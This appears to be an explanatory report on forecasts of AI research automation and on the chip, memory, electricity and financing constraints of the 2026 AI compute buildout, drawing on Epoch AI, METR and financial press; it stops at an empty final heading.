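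| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of work automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in productivity gains per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

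The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since most of them use METR's estimate or other data from Anthropic. The earliest date, February 2027, is also the least convincing. Three months before, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, so the February forecast comes from a few unusual runs of a model that had just made a bad prediction. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt any would change the broad conclusion.

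Infobae reports that METR is cautious about the estimate at the centre of the forecast and thinks the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. The index Anthropic used may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and has little confidence in that conclusion.

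Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal, arguing that the details could help other companies go faster. In his full reply, published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

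Other inputs may explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic was also hiring rapidly and spending more on compute of all kinds. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They found that rising spending and other inputs appear to account for much of the acceleration, but left open how much came from AI.

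Naam himself objects that forecasts rely on benchmarks that greatly overstate agents' ability to do real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

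The gap is a good reason to distrust dates extrapolated from a benchmark trend. It matters less for METR's estimate, which measures how fast models improve rather than how long agents can work alone. An 80% success rate is also a strict standard for a laboratory whose staff check the results. At a lower standard, agents handle much longer tasks, and their success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

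The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts most of the evidence but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, though one that works under human supervision.

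## Chips, memory, electricity and the time it takes to build more

Agents and experiments both need chips, and a company that wants more chips depends on a long line of suppliers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that production grows only as fast as its slowest step. Factories print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers, other production lines join the processors to stacks of fast memory, and server makers build the finished chips into machines. Those machines also need a building and electricity.

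### Processors

Nvidia, Google and others design AI processors, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them. Its most advanced factories, or fabs, need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, which take 12 to 18 months to deliver.

TSMC (2026) told analysts in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. A fab approved in December 2026 would therefore reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Upgrading an existing fab takes about two years. TSMC is also converting equipment from its 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one (the numbers are names for successive generations).

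TSMC plans to start volume production at four more 3-nanometre fabs by the end of 2028. One in Taiwan should start in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona in the third quarter. A second in Taiwan and one in Japan should follow in 2028. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October 2026. Almost all the processors that AI companies receive in 2027 will still come from fabs that TSMC started before this year.

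Until recently, AI companies could get more processors by outbidding phone and computer makers. In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's most advanced processor output, according to Epoch AI. They have less room to outbid others now, because Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to the 3-nanometre process that other customers also want. In April an analyst at JPMorgan said that TSMC's customers called wafers their biggest constraint, and TSMC expected supply to stay very tight.

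### Advanced packaging

A processor can work only as fast as data reaches it. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, places the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the two.

Packaging was the first serious bottleneck of the boom. In late 2024 and early 2025, the same four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). They could gain little by outbidding other customers, such as phone makers, so they had to wait for new production lines, which take less time to add than a fab. TSMC processed about 14,500 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and planned to reach about 34,000 a year later.

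The packaging shortage eased during 2025 but has since returned. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a rival packaging technology because customers who can get their chips packaged elsewhere will buy more of TSMC's processors. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that demand for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging technology, was still strong in October.

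### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a fast, stacked form of DRAM, the working memory in every computer. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung had 83% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, and the American company Micron had nearly all the rest, according to Gray in *Korea's Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion*.

Demand for HBM grows faster than the number of chips, because each new chip needs more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. HBM's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

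Memory makers can produce more HBM by making less ordinary memory. Blaze Media's *Smartphone and laptop prices are rising. Here's why they won't stop* (2026) reports that, according to Micron, each bit of HBM takes up wafer space that could have produced three bits of ordinary memory.

The ratio is high because of how manufacturers build HBM. They make each layer of memory thinner than a sheet of paper, put thousands of tiny holes in it for vertical wiring, and stack eight or twelve layers. The holes and extra circuits take up space that could store data, and a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. Suppose the holes and circuits double the area needed per bit, and each of twelve layers has a 3% chance of a fatal fault. Only 69% of stacks (0.97^12) would work, so each usable bit would need 2/0.69, or about 2.9, times the normal area.

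Memory makers have almost nothing left to sell. SK Hynix reportedly sold its whole 2026 output in advance, and data centres will use about 70% of the world's memory this year, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. A new memory fab costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to start production. Micron expects its next Idaho fab to produce its first wafers in mid-2027, a second Idaho fab to follow in late 2028, and a New York fab to follow after 2030.

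Analysts cited in Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* expect supply to still meet only about 60% of demand for HBM by the end of 2027. The bank UBS expects the wider memory shortage to last until the second quarter of 2028, while the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group expects it to last through 2030. He has an interest in persuading customers to sign long contracts, but he also knows his company's construction plans.

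### Why suppliers expand more slowly than their customers spend

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet are on course to spend about $650 billion on AI data centres in 2026, three times as much as in 2024. Memory makers are expanding much more cautiously. The research firm Counterpoint expects their output to grow by about 7.5% a year, but it would have to grow by about 12% a year to meet demand.

Memory makers have lost a lot of money by expanding too quickly. OhmyNews' *'삼전닉스' 고점은 어디일까?* describes the same sequence in each of the industry's four great booms since 1993: prices soared, manufacturers built more fabs, supply overtook demand, and prices collapsed. During the latest glut, in early 2023, the industry had 31 weeks' worth of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*.

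Long lead times make overestimating demand growth more expensive. Suppose a manufacturer expects demand to grow 2.5-fold a year, and a new fab takes three years to build. The manufacturer must plan for nearly 16 times today's demand (2.5^3). If demand only doubles each year, it will reach eight times today's level, and about half of the capacity will be idle. With a lead time of one year, the same error would leave only a fifth idle.

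Suppliers also lose less by building too little than by building too much, because an empty fab still costs billions of dollars, while a shortage lets them charge more for what they already make. In July Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin (TSMC's was 68%). CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* notes that chip suppliers and their shareholders benefit from the shortage.

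TSMC has similar worries about its customers' forecasts. Wei said he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but he didn't believe the total of their forecasts. If three companies each expect to win half the market, for example, their orders will add up to 150% of it. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and checks the progress of data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. Even after these checks, it raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion.

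Customers can persuade suppliers to build more by taking on some of the risk. Micron has 16 long-term agreements that include minimum prices and cash deposits, with about $100 billion of deliveries still to come. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Such deals could lead suppliers to start building sooner, but they can't shorten construction much.

Investors are still nervous. Between June 22 and July 16, 2026, SK Hynix's shares fell 38% and Samsung's fell 29%. Many of the new memory fabs will open in 2027 and 2028, and if AI companies cut their spending around then, the industry could have another glut.

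### Servers and data centres

Companies such as Foxconn and Dell build servers by combining AI chips with ordinary processors, networking equipment and more memory. A large order of AI chips has typically taken about half a year to arrive. Ordinary memory can also delay a server, and its lead time has grown to more than 40 weeks, according to Ellis's *The global memory shortage*. Ellis works for a company that maintains older servers, so he benefits if customers put off buying new ones, but his account fits memory makers' reports that they have sold out.

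A large data centre usually takes one to two years to build. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its first Colossus site in Memphis in 122 days, partly because it used an existing factory building. Very large sites can take longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power. Companies usually open these sites in stages, so the first chips can start running much earlier.

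In November 2026 the largest AI data centre by power capacity was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing equipment can draw 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. SpaceX's Colossus 2 comes second with 946 megawatts. About 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order could easily be wrong. The sites also use different chips, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin in 2028.

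Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. That is growth of 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold a year, so compute per watt has risen by about 40% a year, which matches the rate at which chips have become more energy-efficient. For comparison, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months.

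### Electricity, builders and neighbours

Building power plants is affordable for companies that can afford AI chips. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that enough gas-fired capacity to run one H100 would cost between $1,500 and $4,000 to build, compared with about $30,000 for the chip. The main problem is time. The same study gave these lead times for the United States:

| What a new project needs | Typical lead time in 2024 |
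|---|---|
| Gas or solar plant | Under 2 years |
| Electrical transformer | Up to 2 years |
| Connection of a new power plant to the grid | About 5 years |
| Transmission line | About 10 years |

A company can build a gas plant in two years and then wait another three to connect it to the grid. Some developers avoid this queue by generating electricity on site. Colossus 2 has used seven 35-megawatt gas turbines, with batteries to cover peaks in demand, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. Its owner also ordered a power plant from abroad because of a shortage in the United States. Developers who generate on site have to wait for equipment instead, and three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) make most of the world's large gas turbines.

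So far, the shortage of electricity has not stopped the largest sites from growing. But Epoch AI's figures include data centres only after construction has started, so they leave out projects that developers abandoned before then because they couldn't get power or permission.

Fabs, data centres and power plants also compete for electricians, pipefitters and other skilled construction workers. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers experienced in installing chipmaking equipment. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four to five years, so higher wages will at first mostly move workers between projects, as they do with AI researchers. Epoch AI acknowledges that its lead-time estimates leave out the time needed to train workers, which makes the estimates somewhat optimistic.

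Local opposition is harder to predict. Residents object to noise, water use, air pollution from gas turbines and possible increases in electricity bills. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre known as Project Blue. The developer then continued with a different design outside the city, which suggests that opposition may delay or move a project rather than end it. Utilities can also object, as two did when Amazon tried to buy 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They asked regulators to limit the purchase to 300 megawatts, arguing that the deal would let Amazon avoid paying its share of the cost of the grid.

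### How fast the world's AI compute is growing

On October 29, 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia was introducing the H100 and ChatGPT had just created a surge in demand.

Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a pause between chip generations, because the data end before Nvidia recorded any sales of Rubin. By contrast, shipments of Google's chips from its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to the equivalent of two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

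The total stock of AI compute is growing at a similar rate, having increased 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported in January 2026 that the stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. If it keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 40 million in early 2027.

Better chips account for a large part of this growth. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that rate still holds, suppliers can increase the compute they sell 2.5-fold a year by making only about 1.6 times as many chips each year. Energy efficiency improves more slowly, by about 1.4-fold a year, so each year's new chips need about 1.8 times as much electricity as the previous year's.

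### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, much faster than the world's supply of compute. One reason is that the runs take longer. The training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

A company that waits before starting a run can use better methods and cheaper chips. Suppose it wants a model ready by a fixed date and starts training *L* years earlier. The effective compute it gets for its money is proportional to

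*L* × e^(−*gL*)

where *g* is the combined rate at which methods and chips improve. The first factor rises with a longer run, and the second falls because the company has to commit to its methods and chips earlier. The product is largest when *L* = 1/*g*.

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and compute per dollar rises 1.35-fold, *g* is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate (range 6.1 to 14.2 months). If AI agents speed up research so that efficiency grows sixfold a year, the best length falls below six months.

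On current trends, Epoch AI expects training time to reach this limit around May 2027, though it could be as late as 2029. If training compute has been growing fourfold a year, it would then grow only 2.9-fold a year, unless companies add chips faster. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling of compute, that slowdown would reduce progress by about two points a year.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It studied four possible constraints and estimated the largest training run each would allow.

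| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Latency, the delay as signals pass through a model and between chips, limits how fast a model can be trained. Many training steps must happen in order, so beyond a certain point extra chips can't make training finish sooner. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was similar. Epoch AI expected electricity to limit training runs first, followed by chip production.

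So far, chip production has been the first limit to tighten. Packaging ran short in late 2024, then memory in 2025, and by mid-2026 packaging and advanced processors were both in very short supply. The study had already identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the immediate bottlenecks, but described wafer supply as unlikely to be the main limit.

It also underestimated how quickly companies would find electricity. Its central projection was that American AI data centres would have about 30 gigawatts by 2030, up from roughly 3 at the end of 2023. By late 2025, AI data centres worldwide already had a capacity of around 30 gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. About 72% of AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, so the country probably had more than 20 gigawatts by then.

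The forecast of 2 × 10^29 operations still looks reasonable. Epoch AI calculated that a run of that size would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. It also calculated that one laboratory could get at most about a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need about 100 million. At 2.6-fold growth a year, it will have that many by early 2028. The run would also need about 6 gigawatts, nearly three times the planned capacity of the largest site under construction, so a laboratory would probably have to spread it over several sites. Electricity could therefore still be the tighter limit by 2030, as the study predicted.

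### How longer lead times slow growth

Epoch AI later argued that the growth of a laboratory's total compute would slow even if investors were still willing to pay for it. A small laboratory can rent chips within days, but a larger one has to wait for a new data centre to be built, and the largest may have to wait for a new chip factory.

| Investment in compute | Main obstacle | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
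| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new fab | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in spending. Longer lead times slow growth if investors want to see the results of one expansion before they pay for the next.

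Suppose investors will always fund another tenfold expansion of a laboratory's compute once the last one has opened. If each expansion takes a year to build, the laboratory will have 1,000 times its original compute after three years. If the first takes one year, the second two and the third three, the same growth will take six years. Annual growth will fall from tenfold to 3.2-fold and then 2.2-fold, even though investors fund every expansion.

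Epoch AI applied this reasoning to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have $1 trillion of compute around 2030. Epoch AI's best guess was that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. The delay depends heavily on how the waits add up. Adding one year to the first tenfold increase and two years to the second gives a date of about 2033. Epoch AI also acknowledged that lead times might grow by only four months for each tenfold increase.

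The argument assumes that companies wait for results, but many no longer do. They sign memory contracts for three to five years, and TSMC is building fabs for products its customers haven't yet launched. Ordering in advance lets construction projects overlap, so growth can continue despite long lead times, but it also makes a wrong forecast more expensive. A laboratory can also delay the effect on its models by using a larger share of its chips for training. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years.

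## Who pays for the growth and how long it can last

A laboratory that orders chips and data centres years ahead has to commit money before it knows how many customers it will have. Part of that money comes from current customers, and the rest comes from investors and lenders who expect it to have many more.

### The financing loop

Better models bring in revenue and raise investors' expectations, which helps a laboratory fund more compute, and it uses that compute to make better models. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, calls this loop the company's "compounding advantage" and counts efficiency as part of it. When chips and software get cheaper to run, customers find more uses worth paying for, so total spending can rise even as each task costs less.

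The loop has a long delay because Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. It earned $0.40 for each dollar of compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Demand had grown much faster than the compute bill. If revenue in the second quarter of 2026 had been half as large, Anthropic would have owed nearly the same bill and earned only about $1.04 for each dollar of compute.

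Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Revenue has grown at a similar rate. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined revenue at $30 billion a year in January 2026 and $105 billion a year in August.

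At Anthropic, customers now pay for most of the compute in use, and outside money pays for growth. In the third quarter the company earned $17 billion and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). But its obligations and planned investments came to $895 billion, of which $70 billion falls due within a year.

### Where the cloud companies get their money

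OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so someone else usually has to buy it first. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their combined capital expenditure was $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Some of that went on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

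Until recently, the five cloud companies could pay for this growth from the cash their businesses generated. But between 2023 and early 2026, their capital expenditure grew by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by only 23%. In June, Epoch AI calculated that their combined capital expenditure would exceed their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It expected Google's parent, Alphabet, to reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Both reached it sooner than that, and by November Microsoft was the only one of the five whose capital expenditure was still below its operating cash flow.

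A company can spend more cash than it takes in and still report a profit. If it buys $30 billion of servers and expects them to last five years, it pays at once but deducts only $6 billion a year from its profits. All five companies were still profitable in June. But the deductions continue for years, so profits will suffer later if the servers don't bring in enough revenue.

The companies have filled the gap by selling shares and borrowing. Alphabet alone raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

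| Source of money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold or priced by AI companies, including Google, Meta and Oracle | Over $300 billion | 2026, to mid-November |
| Bonds from large cloud companies | Over $305 billion | 2026, expected total |
| Private investment in OpenAI | $122 billion | January to September 2026 |
| Private investment in Anthropic | $95 billion | January to September 2026 |

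Adding up the rows would overstate the money available, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay much of what they raise to the cloud companies as rent. The bond figure comes from the Bank of England. It is more than double the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

### Borrowing against future rent

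Lenders will also pay for chips directly if a laboratory promises to rent them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies them, has promised to cover much of any remaining loss.

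Broadcom's promise protects $30 billion of the debt. Most of that carries 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion carries 8.5%. Because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last, Broadcom's promise could be worth at most the 2.75 percentage point difference to lenders, or $660 million a year on $24 billion of debt.

The data centres for these chips have similar financing. Five projects have borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, and Google protects the lenders against some losses if the tenant, Fluidstack, stops paying rent. In total, lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI therefore thinks a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

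The Information takes the opposite view in its introduction to a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. It describes capital as the main bottleneck, because developers can take years to finance and build the infrastructure. Both accounts could be right about different companies. Google and Broadcom back Anthropic's borrowing, while a smaller company without such a partner has to pay more or wait.

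These guarantees also tie the suppliers' finances to their customers'. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose a major customer just when it had to pay Anthropic's lenders.

### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 was the largest on record. Investors bought about 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81 billion. About $79 billion of this went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* reports that the shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion.

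Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic shares at the offer price. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC's investment arm took the rest. All seven can profit when Anthropic buys more compute, so some of their investment will return to them as sales. Part of the $26 billion fulfilled earlier promises to invest.

Together, the two sales brought Anthropic about $105 billion after fees. It already had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, for a total of roughly $237 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of Anthropic's largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. The $237 billion would cover those deals for about 2.3 years if Anthropic had no revenue and no other expenses.

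Anthropic has some room to cut back. SpaceX's chips account for about $37 billion of the $103 billion, and from early 2027 Anthropic can cancel that deal on 90 days' notice. It can't easily leave most of its other deals.

### Taking a larger share of existing compute

The largest laboratories' compute has been growing faster than the world's supply. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster because it started with a small share of that stock. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together still used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

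Most of the rest was already in use. Meta uses large numbers of chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users, Google uses about half of its AI compute for cloud customers, and smaller developers run their own models. A frontier laboratory can increase its compute without new chips being made if it pays enough to take over some of this capacity. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely reason the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026.

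This kind of growth has to end. Suppose two firms start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. After *t* years, their share is

20% × (4/3)^*t*

It reaches about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. About seven months later it would pass 100%, which is impossible.

Epoch AI presents this as a simple illustration, and the dates depend heavily on the growth rates. If the world's stock keeps growing at its more recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, the two firms will reach the limit sooner, unless their own growth slows too.

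| Yearly growth: two firms / world | Share after 2.5 years | Time to double their share | Time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold / 3-fold | 41% | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4-fold / 2.6-fold | 59% | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 3-fold / 2.6-fold | 29% | 4.8 years | 9.7 years |

Rivals' use of compute keeps the practical limit on OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share below 100%. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceX's AI division together used the equivalent of 3.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 20% of the roughly 16 million then working. If those three keep that share, OpenAI and Anthropic can reach at most 80%. Long contracts will make some of that 80% hard to get at any price.

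### The size of the economy

Once the leading laboratories can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For it to keep quadrupling each year, the industry would have to add four times as much compute each year as the year before. Chips give about 30% more compute per dollar each year, so spending would have to grow about threefold a year (4/1.3). Epoch AI says, more cautiously, that capital expenditure would have to more than double annually.

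In May, Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The table starts from $1 trillion in 2027 and compares later spending with a world economy of $110 trillion, roughly its present size.

| Year | Growing 70% a year | Doubling every year | Tripling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion (1%) | $1 trillion (1%) | $1 trillion (1%) |
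| 2029 | $2.9 trillion (3%) | $4 trillion (4%) | $9 trillion (8%) |
| 2031 | $8.4 trillion (8%) | $16 trillion (15%) | $81 trillion (74%) |

Tripling every year would soon require most of the world's output, even if factories and power companies could expand that quickly. Doubling every year would become impossible a few years later. Even the cloud companies' recent growth of 70% a year looks unsustainable beyond the early 2030s, unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

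Past investment booms are only a rough guide to how much a country will spend on one technology. Railway investment peaked at about 6% of the American economy in the 1880s, according to an estimate in Understanding AI's *16 charts that explain the AI boom* (2025). The five cloud companies' capital expenditure rose from 0.82% of US GDP in 2024 to 2.3% in the first nine months of 2026, although they spent some of it abroad. Their spending could more than double again as a share of GDP before it matched the railway peak.

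Goldman Sachs expects much slower growth than any column of the table shows. It forecasts $7.6 trillion of AI capital expenditure between 2026 and 2031 (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). That averages less than $1.3 trillion a year, so spending would have to level off soon after 2027. Buntz reported the figure in June, and actual spending has risen quickly since.

### Whether revenue can catch up

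AI companies' total revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October 2026, according to an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that Understanding AI cites. Revenue had grown 4.2-fold in a year. The five cloud companies' capital expenditure was running at $920 billion a year and had grown 2.2-fold. If both trends continued, revenue would overtake capital expenditure in about 18 months.

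That comparison is crude. Exponential View's estimate for June was only about $175 billion after removing double counting, so the October figure probably covers more types of business. Revenue must also pay for electricity and staff, but it needn't exceed capital expenditure in any one year for the investment to pay off, because the equipment lasts several years.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If it stayed at 47%, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year. Growth could slow a lot more before falling below the rate that Exponential View calculates would cover the company's costs, which is about 2% a month, or 27% a year, through 2030.

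Growth is certain to slow eventually. You and Bye point out that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They argue that either growth slows within six years or AI transforms the economy, and that each further year of tripling makes the second outcome more likely. They don't offer the extrapolation as a forecast.

Customers already show some signs of restraint. Of the 85,000 businesses that the payments company Ramp tracks, 45% pay for Anthropic's services, a share that has barely grown since July. OpenAI's share has been flat since mid-2025. Growth therefore increasingly depends on existing customers spending more, but some have set limits. Uber used up a year's AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, Buntz reports. Meta and Microsoft, two of Anthropic's largest customers, are encouraging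 staff to use in-house AI tools instead, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

A shortage of compute may also be holding revenue down. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record spending. If so, new capacity could quickly bring in more revenue, but it would also remove the shortage that helps keep prices high.

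### Whether investors will wait

Investors may lose patience before revenue catches up. According to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026), the Bank of England said in July 2026 that these bets depend on businesses adopting AI widely and profitably, companies building the infrastructure, and the sector having easy access to finance. The need for finance makes a loss of confidence partly self-fulfilling, because a data centre won't open if lenders doubt that it will and refuse to fund it.

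The Bank of England's warnings have become stronger as borrowing has grown. Its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow. In November, the Bank said their demand for money might be helping to push up interest rates worldwide. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the Bank estimated the large cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion and described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

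Off-balance-sheet commitments, such as promises to pay rent or to cover another company's debts, make it hard to see who would lose money if AI revenue fell short of expectations. Several companies may also depend on the same customer, so that customer's failure could affect all of them.

Some investors have already become more careful. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* says some private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders to companies, are turning down more AI deals because they worry that borrowers may not be able to repay. OpenAI raised $11 billion in its latest funding round, less than the $30 billion it had hoped for. Companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November, then recovered part of it.

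Yet in the same month, Anthropic sold its shares above the price range it had first proposed, so investors had not turned against AI as a whole. They seem to be choosing between companies. A general withdrawal is possible, but the evidence in late 2026 points more to higher borrowing costs and less money for weaker companies than to a sudden stop in funding.

Heavier use of debt makes disappointing revenue more dangerous, because companies must pay lenders on fixed dates, while shareholders can't demand their money back. JPMorgan analysts expect companies to borrow about $4.1 trillion for AI capital expenditure between 2026 and 2030, according to The Tribune's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*.

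### What would survive a fall in investment

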